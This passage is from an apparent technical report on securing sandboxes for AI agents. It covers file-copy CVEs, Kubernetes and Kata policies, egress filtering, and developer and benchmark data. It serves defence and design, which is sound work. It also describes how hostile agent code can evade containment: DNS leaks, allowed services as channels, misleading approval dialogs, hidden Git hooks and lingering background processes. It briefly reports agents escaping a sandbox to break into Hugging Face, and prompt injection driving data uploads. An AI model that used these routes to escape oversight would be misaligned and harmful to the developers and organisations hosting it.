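Copying files out is riskier for the caller, because the guest writes the data and a program on the caller's machine interprets it. The best-documented example is `kubectl cp`, the Kubernetes command for copying files to and from containers. To copy files out, it runs `tar` inside the container, sends the archive over the network and unpacks it on the caller's machine. Malicious code in the container can replace `tar` with a program that produces any archive the attacker chooses.

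The first flaw was in the unpacking code, which could both create and follow symbolic links, according to Tenable's *CVE-2019-1002101*. A malicious archive could therefore write files anywhere on the machine where the user had write permission. Kubernetes fixed this in four releases, including 1.14.0.

The fix was incomplete. Smith (2019), in *[ANNOUNCE] Incomplete fixes for CVE-2019-1002101, kubectl cp potential directory traversal*, credits a researcher at Atredis Partners with finding another way to do the same thing during a security audit of Kubernetes. Kubernetes fixed this second flaw, CVE-2019-11246, in version 1.14.2 and two older release series.

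In August, *CVE-2019-11249 kubernetes* (Fowler, 2019) recorded a third flaw that both earlier fixes had missed. Kubectl's developers then added a stricter check on the destination of every file in the archive, according to Alibaba Cloud. CVE-2019-11251 followed a month later. Launchpad's *CVE 2019-11251* says a combination of two links could still place a file outside the destination folder.

Kubernetes patched three older series again, trying to keep "safe" links working. In version 1.16.0, it removed symbolic link support from `kubectl cp`. Bruner (2019), in *Beyond Patching*, still recommended finding ways to avoid the command, partly because kubectl can't inspect the container's files directly and has to rely on the archive. Bruner also points out that `tar` began as a backup tool, so it tries to capture everything it finds, which conflicts with selecting only safe files.

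These fixes were hard to get right because a path is only text until the operating system resolves it. A check may approve `results/today/report.txt` because it starts with `results/`. But if `today` is a link to a folder outside `results/`, the operating system follows it and writes the file there. A more reliable approach is to open the destination folder once and restrict every later file operation to that folder, even if the path contains links.

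Developers still make the mistake of checking a file's destination as text and then using a path that the operating system resolves through links. OSV's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026) describes this flaw in a library that several Docker products use to unpack archives. It affected `docker cp`, Docker's copy command for containers, and Docker fixed it in version 29.7.0 of its command-line tool and version 0.38.0 of Docker Sandboxes.

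Checks that compare paths as text can fail even without links. In the agent toolkit Network-AI, the code that confined agents to one folder compared only the beginning of each path. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58481* (2026) reports that it therefore also accepted neighbouring folders whose names started with that folder's name. Version 5.12.2 fixed this.

### Host programs that ran the container's code

Docker's developers had tried to stop `docker cp` from following links to the host's files. When a user copied files out of a container, Docker started a helper on the host and confined it to the container's folder with `chroot`, a Linux feature that makes a program treat one folder as the whole filesystem.

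This protection caused CVE-2019-14271. The helper loaded some of its shared libraries (code that programs load as they run) only after the `chroot`, so it took them from the container. The Register's *Update Docker* (2019) explains that the helper had full administrator rights on the host and none of the container's restrictions, so a hostile library could take control of the host. The flaw affected only the 19.03 series, and Docker fixed it in version 19.03.1 by making the helper use Docker's own copy of the library.

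A very similar flaw appeared in 2026 in copying files into a container. When a user uploaded a compressed archive, Docker's background service on the host looked for the decompression program among the container's files and ran it with administrator rights. OSV's *CVE-2026-41567* (2026) attributes this to two steps done in the wrong order. Docker version 29.5.1 fixed the flaw.

Two more flaws from 2026 were race conditions. Before copying files into a container, Docker attaches the container's storage volumes to a temporary view of its files. Docker's *CVE-2026-42306* describes how, between two steps of this process, a program in the container could replace a folder with a link and make Docker attach a volume over a path on the host. Docker fixed the related race, described in *CVE-2026-41568*, with a Go feature that opens the container's folder once and blocks links that lead out of it.

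For users who couldn't update, the suggested workarounds for two of these three flaws included blocking the API endpoint for uploading archives. This is good evidence for leaving upload out of a fixed provider API. As with terminals, the evidence is stronger for containers than for microVMs, where a guest agent can handle the files inside the guest.

### Shared folders and other recent flaws

A shared folder is the most convenient method because nobody has to copy anything. Docker Sandboxes shares the current folder by default, so the agent and the developer edit the same files. While the guest runs, the virtual machine's file server on the host answers its requests, and the control plane doesn't check each request.

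Even with a microVM, this gives a hostile guest a lot of host code to attack. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* describes a flaw in the file server on Macs, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The server kept the path of a file the guest had deleted and followed links when it reopened that path. A guest that replaced a folder in the path with a link could read or change files elsewhere on the host, and possibly run code there.

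A hostile guest can ignore any restriction that only the guest enforces. In August, Docker disclosed that it had applied one kind of read-only setting only inside the guest. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), the host's file server still accepted writes, so code in the guest could change files that the developer had shared as read-only.

`sbx cp`, the copy command in Docker Sandboxes, also had a flaw involving links. A hostile guest could place a link in the shared folder so that when the developer next copied something, the command might copy a private file into the guest or overwrite a file elsewhere on the host.

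stack.watch lists 12 vulnerabilities for Docker Sandboxes in 2026. Six involve shared folders, copying, or files that a guest could have changed, with an average severity of 7.7. The other six average 5.5, and the only one about published ports scored 2.4. This is a small sample from a single product, and researchers may have looked harder at its file handling, but it does suggest that file transfer deserves at least as much suspicion as port forwarding.

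Flaws in other agent sandboxes have similar causes:

- Daytona used a volume name from the caller to build a path on the host without confining the result to the intended folder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54319* (2026), this could give a sandbox access to other customers' data or to the host.
- NanoClaw, a program that runs agents in containers, collected outgoing files from an "outbox" folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7875* (2026) explains that the host trusted names and links the container had written there, so it could read or delete files outside the folder.
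- BoxLite, a microVM sandbox, unpacked container images on the host without accounting for links to absolute paths. A malicious image could write files on the host, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46703* (2026). Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw.

### Narrower ways to move files

The example specification accepts an input only if its contents match the declared hash. Prasakis similarly pins SideKernel's own Linux kernel and original root filesystem to fixed SHA-256 hashes.

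A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the caller declared, so the hash will still match if a misled agent declares a malicious file. The check is more useful when someone other than the caller has approved the hash beforehand.

Names are safer than paths only if the provider never inserts them into a path, a mistake Daytona made. A provider can avoid this by saving each input under its own random number and keeping a table that matches names to numbers. For outputs, the guest agent opens the declared file inside the guest and sends back only its bytes, which the host saves at a path it chooses. NanoClaw's host code instead used names and links the container supplied.

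Large datasets and tools can go in a read-only disk image that the provider attaches to many guests. The guest's kernel interprets the files, while the host only returns numbered blocks of data. The host also has to enforce the read-only setting. Someone still has to build the image, and BoxLite's flaw shows why it is safer to unpack untrusted material inside a guest.

Docker's clone mode mounts the developer's repository read-only and gives the agent a private clone to work on inside the microVM. The agent can still read everything in the mounted folder, including any ignored files that contain passwords.

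To request a file outside the shared folder, the agent runs SideKernel's `sk-drop` command in the guest with the file's path on the Mac. For each request, macOS shows the user a dialog outside the sandbox, and SideKernel delivers the file only if the user approves. Dragging a file into a Claude session triggers the same command. With Docker's `sbx cp`, the user instead opens another terminal, recalls the sandbox's name and types the destination path.

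The dialog is useful because the guest can't click it. But a hostile agent still chooses which path to request and can invent a plausible reason, and a user who has already approved several harmless files may not read the next path carefully. `sk-drop` can also deliver whole folders, so one approval may cover hundreds of files that the user hasn't looked at.

### A repository in, a patch out

A *patch* is a text file that lists which lines to add and remove in other files. It suits coding work because the caller gets only the changes and can read them before applying them.

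Suppose an AI agent outside the guest has to fix a function that fails to recognize blank postcodes. The names and values in this example are invented. The harness first uses the command `git archive` to pack one commit of the repository. The archive contains the project's committed files but no ignored files, no history and no `.git` folder, where Git keeps its settings. The harness then declares the archive and one output:

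```json
{"op": "create", "image": "python-git", "memory_mb": 512,
 "inputs": [{"name": "repo.tar", "size": 184320, "sha256": "c81d..."}],
 "outputs": ["change.patch"]}
```

After staging the archive, the harness sends an "execute" request that unpacks it into `/work` and starts a new Git repository there, with the original files as a baseline. The agent reads the code, edits the function and runs the tests with further "execute" requests. A last one writes the differences to the declared output:

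```json
{"op": "execute", "guest": "g-2b90",
 "argv": ["bash", "-c",
          "cd /work && git add -N . && git diff > /output/change.patch"],
 "timeout_ms": 30000, "output_limit": 65536}
```

The `git add -N` part makes Git include new files in the patch. The harness reads `change.patch` by name and gets this text, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one:

```diff
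diff --git a/src/postcode.py b/src/postcode.py
--- a/src/postcode.py
+++ b/src/postcode.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def is_missing(postcode):
-    return postcode is None
+    return postcode is None or postcode.strip() == ""
```

The patch is as untrusted as any other reply. Before showing it to anyone, the harness checks its size and neutralizes control characters. It also checks every filename in the patch and rejects absolute paths, paths containing "..", and anything in `.git`. If a person approves the change, the harness applies it to a new branch. The harness can also rerun the tests in a second guest, created from the original archive and the patch, to exclude any other changes the first guest may have made.

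The filename check matters because some files run without anyone starting them. In 2026, researchers at Pillar Security found that tools on the host may act on files that a sandboxed agent wrote, as Techzine reported. Docker's examples of such files include build scripts, editor task settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Docker warns that hooks don't appear in `git diff`, so a developer who shares a folder with an agent could review every listed change and still miss a hook. A harness can require a closer review of any patch that changes a build script.

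Docker's clone mode returns changes as Git commits, which the developer fetches from the sandbox. Commits keep the history of the work, but the host's Git has to process data from the guest. Some versions of Docker Sandboxes also ran Git on the host without neutralizing settings that an agent might have changed through a shared folder. Those settings could make Git start a program on the host, according to stack.watch. Version 0.50.0 fixed the flaw.

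A patch is less useful for images, compiled programs and other binary files, because a reviewer can't read the changes. Large patches are also hard to review. When an agent updates a project's dependencies, the patch may contain thousands of generated lines, which few people will read in full. It's probably safer then to have the reviewer approve the short list of dependencies and let a trusted build system generate the rest.

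### Files inside commands

Even without upload, a caller can put a file's text in an "execute" request:

```json
{"op": "execute", "guest": "g-2b90",
 "argv": ["bash", "-c", "echo 'print(1)' > /work/new.py"],
 "timeout_ms": 5000, "output_limit": 1024}
```

A caller can send binary files the same way by encoding them as base64, which makes them about a third larger. Linux limits a single command argument to 128 KiB, so a 10 MB file would need a little over 100 requests. If the sandbox allows outbound connections, the guest can download the file instead.

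Omitting upload still removes the provider's privileged code for unpacking archives and choosing paths. It also makes transfers easier to audit, because a log of full command arguments contains every file sent inside a command. A download over open egress leaves much less evidence, perhaps only an address. A provider can also cap the size of each "execute" request, which makes large transfers slow and easy to notice.

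When a file-copying feature is removed, users who still need it may build a less safe replacement. When Kubernetes removed support for symbolic links from `kubectl cp`, it advised users in the release notes to run `tar` through `kubectl exec` if they needed them. Bruner points out that this workaround recreated the conditions behind the original flaws, without the partial protection of the patches.

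## Where the limits are enforced and which channels remain

The security gained by removing an operation depends on which part of the system it is removed from. Kubernetes removed link support from kubectl, a client program, but left the underlying operation in place, so users could rebuild the feature with `tar` and `kubectl exec`.

### Four ways for an operation to be missing

| Why the operation is missing | Who can bring it back |
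|---|---|
| The client doesn't offer it | Anyone with the same credentials and a different client |
| The control plane refuses it | Anyone who can change the caller's permissions or knows a second route to the operation |
| The guest agent's policy denies it | Anyone who can replace the policy or take over the guest agent |
| The code does not exist | Anyone who can install new software in the provider's systems |

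The table runs from the weakest protection to the strongest, assuming that the attacker is an outside caller.

A limit that exists only in one client can be bypassed with another, as Crabbox shows. According to Crabbox's *Freestyle Provider*, Crabbox has no SSH path to the virtual machines of Freestyle, a hosting company, and runs every command through Freestyle's API. But the machines do accept SSH. Freestyle's *SSH Access* describes logins through a gateway, connections from code editors, and a command that forwards guest ports to the developer's computer. Freestyle's own client can open an SSH session with an API key. Crabbox also logs in with an API key, so anyone who stole it from a Crabbox user could get a live shell. The "No SSH" label that Crabbox's provider list gives Freestyle means only that the provider handles command execution. Cloudflare Dynamic Workers has the same label but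 offers no SSH to any client.

Limits that the control plane enforces apply to every client, so a misled agent can't get around them by switching tools. For example, Sail Research, which rents out sandboxes called Sailboxes, rejects any request to enable SSH or expose a port on a Sailbox that has no network, according to its *sailboxes network policy*. An administrator can still grant too much access by mistake.

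A policy in the guest agent still applies if an attacker takes over the control plane, because the check happens inside the guest. It is much weaker against hostile code already running there, which can replace the agent and its policy if it has administrator rights. That code can't edit permissions stored in the control plane.

No setting can turn on an operation whose code does not exist, but a caller with "execute" can still install a substitute inside the guest. Crabbox's *Boxd* describes a legitimate example, in which Crabbox uses boxd's command API to set up an SSH server in the guest, with a separate key for each rental. The network rules determine whether anyone can connect to such a server.

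### Kubernetes permissions

In Kubernetes, the control plane does the refusing. Containers run in *pods*, groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Running a command in a pod, attaching to a program and forwarding a port are each a *subresource* of the pod, with a name that a role must list separately. *RBAC*, a guide to Kubernetes permissions, gives the verb each one needs:

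| Subresource | Verb | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `pods/exec` | `create` | Running a command in a container |
| `pods/attach` | `create` | Connecting to a program that is already running |
| `pods/portforward` | `create` | Forwarding a port to the pod |

Suppose a monitoring program asks to run `date` in a pod called `web`. The API server identifies the caller and looks for a role that grants it `create` on `pods/exec` for that pod. If there is no such role, the server returns an error and the container never receives the request. Permission to read or create `pods` is not enough, because it doesn't cover subresources such as `pods/exec`.

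Kubernetes roles can grant permissions but not deny them. An administrator blocks an operation by not granting it, so a single broad role can allow it again. A role that grants every verb on every resource includes all three subresources. Because of the WebSocket flaw, even `get` on every resource could be enough to run commands through OpenShift's web terminal, according to a Red Hat support article.

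According to jorijn's *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production*, Kubernetes deliberately left the kubelet's own route for running commands under the old `nodes/proxy` permission. An administrator who wants to prevent live shells therefore has to search every role for both `nodes/proxy` and `pods/exec`. Users who can create pods can also start a new one with any command they like.

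Kubernetes RBAC permissions apply to whole operations. A role can't allow `date` but block `bash`, because `create` on `pods/exec` covers every command in the container. A provider that wants finer limits has to check the command in its own control plane or in the guest agent.

### The Kata agent policy

Kata Containers runs a guest agent in each of its small virtual machines. The Kata runtime on the host sends the agent requests to start containers, run commands, copy files and read output. A policy can restrict which requests the agent accepts and with what parameters, according to Edgeless Systems, which develops confidential-computing software. Policies are text files written in Rego, a policy language. According to Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service*, the guest evaluates the rules on every call from outside the virtual machine.

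Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* recommends a base policy with these three lines:

```rego
ReadStreamRequest := false
ExecProcessRequest := false
SetPolicyRequest := false
```

The first line stops the host from reading the output of programs in the guest, and the second stops it from starting extra commands. The third stops the host from replacing the policy. Without it, the host could send a more permissive policy and then make the requests that the old one refused. A complete policy also has to allow the requests needed to start and stop containers.

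Setting `CopyFileRequest := false` would refuse all file copying, but Kubernetes uses copy requests to deliver configuration files and secrets to some guests. Policies therefore tend to allow copying and check the parameters, which is harder to get right. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In github.com/kata-containers/kata-containers* describes an earlier rule that checked only the destination path, although copy requests have other fields and can also create links. Openwall (2026) carries a patch that tightens the rule. The patch first converts each request into a simpler structure without binary data, so that policy authors can check well-defined text and types. The stricter rule no longer supports every kind of mounted folder, though the usual Kubernetes secrets and configuration files should still work.

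Kata's policy protects the guest from the host, which is the reverse of the usual concern with untrusted code. It is mainly used in *confidential containers*, where the customer trusts the code inside and the processor encrypts the guest's memory so that a cloud company's staff and software can't read it. Red Hat's *Kata agent policy support for CoCo* treats every component on the host as untrusted, including the Kata program that sends requests to the guest agent.

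A hostile host might start the guest with a different policy. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, deals with this by using the policy to identify the workload. A pod receives the certificates it needs to join the customer's deployment only if the customer's manifest lists its policy. A guest with an altered policy would still start, but it couldn't join the deployment.

A sandbox for untrusted code can use a Kata policy as a second check. If an administrator grants `pods/exec` by mistake, the request passes the API server and the kubelet, but the guest agent rejects it under that policy. The provider has to confirm that its agent was built with policy support, which Kata Containers' *how to use the kata agent policy* describes as a build option.

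The restrictive settings make debugging harder. Red Hat's plan for a stricter default describes a developer who has to override the policy for one pod to read its logs. Red Hat lists this as a case the new documentation should cover. In a bug Red Hat recorded, a customer's launch file contained no policy and the default one didn't apply either, so the pod failed to start, which is inconvenient but much better than starting with no limits.

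### What an open outbound connection undoes

None of these four kinds of refusal restricts connections that the guest starts. A network connection carries data both ways, whichever side opened it, so if egress is open, an attacker can get the equivalent of a live shell, arbitrary upload and port forwarding even though the provider offers none of them.

The narrow management interface still lets the provider avoid the extra code, and it restricts outside callers who have no cooperating code in the guest. It does almost nothing to stop hostile code in the guest from communicating.

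Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* gives an example in which an attacker uses a prompt injection in a bug report or log entry to make an agent upload private data. Unrestricted egress allows the agent's program to do so. The program could also scan the company's internal network.

Sandboxes commonly allow outbound access by default. E2B's *internet access* says that every sandbox can reach the internet unless the customer turns access off. boxd's isolated machines keep outbound access until the customer sets an allowlist. A new Freestyle machine, by contrast, can reach only what its firewall rules allow. But when Crabbox creates a Freestyle machine, it overrides this default with a rule that allows outbound traffic to all public addresses, so that package downloads and remote tests work.

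### Closed egress and allowlists

With closed egress, the guest can't start any outside connection. Sail Research's no-network setting also disables name lookups. The caller can still run commands and open a live shell, because both use an internal path separate from the Sailbox's network. Mounted storage also keeps working, so hostile code could use it to pass data to another machine if that machine can read the same storage.

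Closed egress suits the worked examples with customer orders and patches, since the caller supplies every input. It is much less practical for a job that must install packages or call a language model. Those jobs need an allowlist, which restricts traffic only as reliably as it identifies destinations.

A list of allowed network addresses and ports is a weak limit because many services share addresses, so allowing one can allow others. Wang and Zheng (2026), whose *Sandlock* is a sandbox for agent-written programs on Linux, call such lists "necessary but not sufficient" and argue that useful rules often concern the web host, path and request type.

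A list of names is easier to read, but a name can point to a different address each time a program looks it up. An attacker who controls an allowed name could point it at a machine on the company's internal network after the check. Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the rest of the run. It doesn't accept wildcards such as `*.example.com` because it couldn't look up every matching name in advance. But a long job may lose access to a service whose address changes.

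A DNS lookup can leak data even if the firewall blocks every connection to the address it returns. To find the address, a resolver may pass the requested name to the domain owner's server, so a hostile program can send out stolen data by putting it in the name. A sandbox therefore has to apply its allowlist to lookups as well as connections.

boxd does this. A customer can create an isolated machine with SSH off and an egress allowlist, or with `none` to block everything. According to boxd, the machine refuses to look up any name that it may not reach. If the customer includes the allowlist in the machine's specification, it applies from the first boot. Otherwise, a program that ran at start-up could send data out before the rules took effect.

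A sandbox may still accept inbound web requests after SSH and egress are closed. An isolated boxd machine keeps its public web address, and according to Crabbox's provider list, boxd forwards public requests to guest port 8000 without authentication. If isolation leaves that route open, hostile code could listen on the port and send data out in its replies. An egress allowlist normally covers only connections that the guest starts, so it probably wouldn't block these replies.

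### Filtering proxies

A filtering proxy receives the guest's outbound connections, checks each one against the rules, and makes the permitted ones on the guest's behalf. It should run outside the guest. Some sandboxes only set an environment variable pointing programs in the guest to a proxy, but hostile code can ignore the variable and connect directly.

Docker Sandboxes sends all outbound TCP traffic, including web requests and SSH, through a proxy on the host. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a resolver checks name lookups against the same policy. By default, Docker blocks UDP, which developers can enable as an experimental feature, and ICMP, which the `ping` command uses.

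Developers choose one of three starting points, described in Docker's *Local policy*:

- "Open" allows all outbound TCP traffic.
- "Balanced" blocks everything except a list of common destinations, such as AI services, package registries and code hosts.
- "Locked Down" starts with no allowed destinations.

Developers can then add their own rules. If one rule allows a destination and another denies it, the deny rule takes precedence. Add-on packages called kits can include allow rules that apply under every preset, so even "Locked Down" may allow some traffic. When no rule matches a request under "Balanced" or "Locked Down", the proxy blocks it and asks the developer for approval. A hostile agent can exploit these prompts in the same way it can exploit SideKernel's file dialog.

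The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted web request to inspect more than its destination. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) explains that the proxy decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again with a certificate that the guest trusts. This also lets the proxy add API keys to requests, as Anthropic's proxy does. The drawbacks are that more code on the host has to parse data from the guest and that the proxy can read private traffic.

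A filter that checks only the domain can't distinguish between cloning a repository from github.com and publishing a stolen password file there. Docker's newer rules can match a request's type, path and parameters, so a developer can allow downloads from one repository and block publishing. But a download request still contains text that the guest chose, and if the guest puts a stolen key in the path, someone who can read the server's logs can recover it. Docker also acknowledges that the proxy can't always determine where a large content-delivery network will send a request.

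### Allowed services become part of the interface

Allowing the guest to reach a destination also gives it access to the operations available there. A package registry delivers new code to the guest, much like an upload. A code host can store and publish files, and a chat service can carry messages in both directions. A provider may offer five carefully checked operations, but a guest that can reach a cloud company's whole API can use hundreds more that the provider didn't design and may not log. Docker warns that one of its default allowlist entries, `*.googleapis.com`, covers many services besides AI.

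Connections to the developer's own computer can be even more powerful. Docker Sandboxes lets agents use Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents. Some of these servers run on the host, outside the microVM. If one of their tools can delete files or start containers, the agent can do so on the host without escaping the microVM.

Docker Sandboxes also turns on SSH agent forwarding by default. If the developer then allows SSH connections to a company server, hostile code may be able to log in there as the developer. A sandbox for untrusted code should have agent forwarding turned off.

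Programs in a local Docker sandbox can still reach the host through its clipboard. They can write text to it but can't read text already there. If a program replaces a harmless command that a developer has copied, the developer might paste a different one into a terminal and run it. Docker advises developers to check the clipboard before pasting anything on the host after running untrusted code.

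A provider can narrow these services the same way it narrows its own operations. For packages, it could run a read-only mirror of approved versions or preinstall the packages in the guest's image. It could give the agent one function that creates a bug report instead of access to the whole bug tracker.

Another approach is to change the allowlist during the job. An example from Vercel has four phases:

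1. The guest downloads its input from a storage bucket.
2. The guest runs the agent, and can reach only the service that supplies the language model.
3. The guest uploads the results to the bucket.
4. The guest loses all network access.

This keeps the bucket out of reach while the agent is working. But if the agent leaves a background process running, that process can use the connection when it reopens in the third phase. The provider should stop every process from the second phase before reopening the connection, or have the host collect the results through "read a named output".

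Sandlock divides a job by data as well as by time. One stage can read private files but has no network access, while another can call an outside service but receives only what the first stage passes to it. This limits the damage from a prompt injection if someone checks what passes between the stages. Many agent tasks are hard to split this way because a single step needs both private data and outside access.

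### Failures at the boundary

Network filters and sandbox boundaries can fail even when the operator has configured them strictly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their sandbox during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that could let agents leak data. For especially sensitive data, blocking all outbound traffic is safer than filtering it, and keeping the data out of the guest is safer still.

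A narrow management API also doesn't protect against flaws in kernels and virtual devices, because an attacker needs only the "execute" operation to run an exploit. Sandlock depends on the host's kernel to enforce its rules, and Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. Firecracker's short device list does help, because it gives guest code fewer virtual devices to attack. Providers with minimal APIs still have to patch their kernels and virtual machine monitors as quickly as other providers do.

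## What narrowing costs developers and agents

Even a well-patched sandbox isolates only the code that people run in it. A developer who finds the sandbox too awkward to use may run the same code on a laptop without isolation, so a provider that narrows its interface has to consider how many users it will lose.

### The case for a whole computer

Freestyle, the hosting company whose machines accept SSH, published *Why sandboxes suck* (Werner, 2026), a blunt attack on narrow sandboxes. Werner agrees that untrusted code needs isolation but objects to providers deciding in advance what an agent can do, arguing that nobody can predict what a job will require.

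A fixed set of tools will not meet all of an agent's needs, and where it falls short, the agent can no longer run something, read the error and try again. To fix a PDF that a user says looks ugly, the agent needs a program that can render it. One bug may appear only in Chromium, and another only after someone installs a native package. An application may need two databases and a development server before it starts. If a library's documentation is wrong, the agent has to build a small test program to find out how the library behaves.

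Werner says a strong model with bash, a browser, internet access and tests is like a junior engineer, while the same model with three custom tools and a simulated shell is like a chatbot. The essay offers no measurements to support this, and Freestyle sells the full virtual machines that Werner recommends.

Werner also complains that a provider's API takes work to use. If a provider has separate operations for packages, previews, processes, storage and logs, its customers have to learn what amounts to a private operating system. Linux already provides all of these, and developers know its tools. Werner would rather choose the boundary first and then give the agent as much of a computer as fits inside it.

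This argument is about open-ended work. For a single function that needs no files or network, Werner recommends the smallest sandbox that works.

### A full computer behind a narrow interface

Most of Werner's examples concern software inside the guest, which a fixed provider API doesn't limit. The PDF renderer, the browser and both databases can run in a microVM that outside callers can reach only through "execute". The agent can also install programs nobody foresaw, if the egress rules let it download them.

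In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement. Their guest is a container with Python and a few scientific libraries, where the model can run any bash command. For tasks with long documents, the harness puts the documents in one folder. At the end of each task, it collects the answer from a designated file. In a chemistry task, the model had only compound names and needed the molecular structures, so it installed Java and a conversion program that the researchers had not supplied.

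Cheng and colleagues compared seven models with and without the sandbox on six kinds of task, including mathematics, chemistry and following detailed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on all six, rising from 85.6% to 92.2% in mathematics. The mathematics score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 46.0% to 32.5%. The experiment shows that an agent can discover what it needs while its harness only supplies files, runs commands and reads an answer. However, the sandbox had internet access, and the experiment didn't compare narrow and wide interfaces.

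Werner's list of what an agent needs from a computer mostly fits this arrangement:

| Demand | Under a fixed provider API |
|---|---|
| Ordinary files, package managers, background services, users and permissions | No conflict, because they are inside the guest |
| Processes that outlast a command | Possible if the provider doesn't kill them when the call ends |
| Snapshots, copies and hibernation | Possible as extra operations with defined inputs and limits |
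| Network access | Depends on the egress rules |
| Port binding | Programs can listen inside the guest, but outside access conflicts |
| SSH when the provider's tools fail | Conflicts |

The two conflicts differ in severity. For ports, Freestyle itself suggests that many customers can manage with a narrow substitute. Its *16 questions you should ask before choosing a sandbox provider* says that encrypted web access may be enough for a service that builds apps from a user's description. More advanced products may need several ports or non-web protocols.

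SSH is harder to replace because nobody knows beforehand which checks an unfamiliar failure will require. Freestyle calls running a command "the baseline" and tells buyers to ask about terminals and SSH as well, because these affect whether a developer can still debug a sandbox after a failure.

A full virtual machine can also have strict access rules. Freestyle, the product Werner prefers, has a restrictive firewall and authorizes SSH separately. It can give an end user a token that works for only one machine and selected Linux accounts, but it lets the customer decide who gets a terminal.

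### What developers report

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, recruited through a professional network, a Zurich startup community, and Georgia Tech's forums and chat channels. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolated environment for them, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight reported difficulty with ports, localhost or networking, eight complained about having to set up tools and logins from scratch, and seven said that sharing files with the host was hard or slow. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, while six of the seven former users said that the security benefit was not worth the effort.

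These answers suggest that ports and files matter to developers, but they don't show how many would refuse a sandbox without them. Current users most often chose Docker Sandboxes and full virtual machines, both of which can usually forward ports and share files. Their users were complaining that these features were awkward to use, not that they were missing. The survey's list of difficulties also had no option for a missing live shell.

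Of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one and 11 didn't know of any good options. Nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and four had looked into sandboxes but found them too difficult. Respondents could choose several reasons, so at most 13 of the 35 cited effort or difficulty. A wider interface might persuade some of them, but it would do little for people who have never considered a sandbox.

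Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal and expects sandbox use among developers generally to be well below 38.2%, because a third of the agent users in the survey worked in security.

Prasakis then turned the main complaints into 23 pass-or-fail tests and ran them on five sandboxes:

| Sandbox | Files (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
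| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The two leaders are seven points ahead of the others, but four of those points come from setup. Docker Sandboxes earned those four for preinstalled agents, snapshots of a running sandbox, and storage for two kinds of secret. A provider could offer all of this without a live shell, port forwarding or arbitrary upload. Only one point of Docker's lead comes from opening ports while the sandbox is running.

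The scores have several weaknesses. Prasakis built one of the products, designed the tests and ran them alone. To limit bias, Prasakis fixed the pass criteria beforehand and counted only built-in features. The scores also give every test equal weight. The results of one test seem inconsistent with its criteria. Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and SmolVM passed the test for copying a file from outside the shared folder by using commands run on the host, which the criteria exclude. Under the written rule, Docker Sandboxes would score 18.

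The selection rules are a bigger problem for judging narrow interfaces. Prasakis tested only local microVM sandboxes for macOS that provide an interactive shell, and excluded CodeRunner, which met the other requirements but had no shell command of its own. The results therefore can't show how developers would manage without a live shell.

### What experiments show about agents

Unlike developers, agents already work one command at a time. But most experiments on agents vary the tools that a harness offers the model, not the operations that a provider offers the harness. A harness can implement an `edit_file` tool by using "execute" to run a small editing script. Another harness might offer the model only bash, even though its provider supports SSH and port forwarding.

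*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, distinguishes between the terminal, the shell, the environment in which commands run, and the harness. It concludes that terminal work does not require a persistent pseudo-terminal.

In 2024, models performed much better with tools designed for them. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. They tested it on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects. The agent solved 18.0% of them, compared with 11.0% for an agent that had only a Linux shell and a demonstration of how to use it. Without the demonstration, the shell agent solved 7.3%.

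Tool design mattered more than the number of tools. SWE-agent solved only 10.3% of tasks without its editing command. It solved 15.7% with no search command, but only 12.0% with one that displayed results one at a time. The model tended to go through all the results, using up its budget. SWE-agent's commands ran on top of the shell, so a provider with only "execute" could probably have supported them with small changes.

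Newer models depend much less on special tools. A later project, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only bash. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% of the tasks, and OpenHands, a much larger harness with file editing and web browsing, solved 77.6%.

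The actual success rates are probably lower. Under the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026), the best score for a bash-only agent fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. The 14 highest-ranked models each lost 15 to 19 points, and their order barely changed. These results don't show whether agents with more tools would lose as much.

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, giving each model either bash alone or bash with seven tools for files, searching and web pages, and keeping the rest of the harness fixed. One of the two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89 command-line tasks.

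| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

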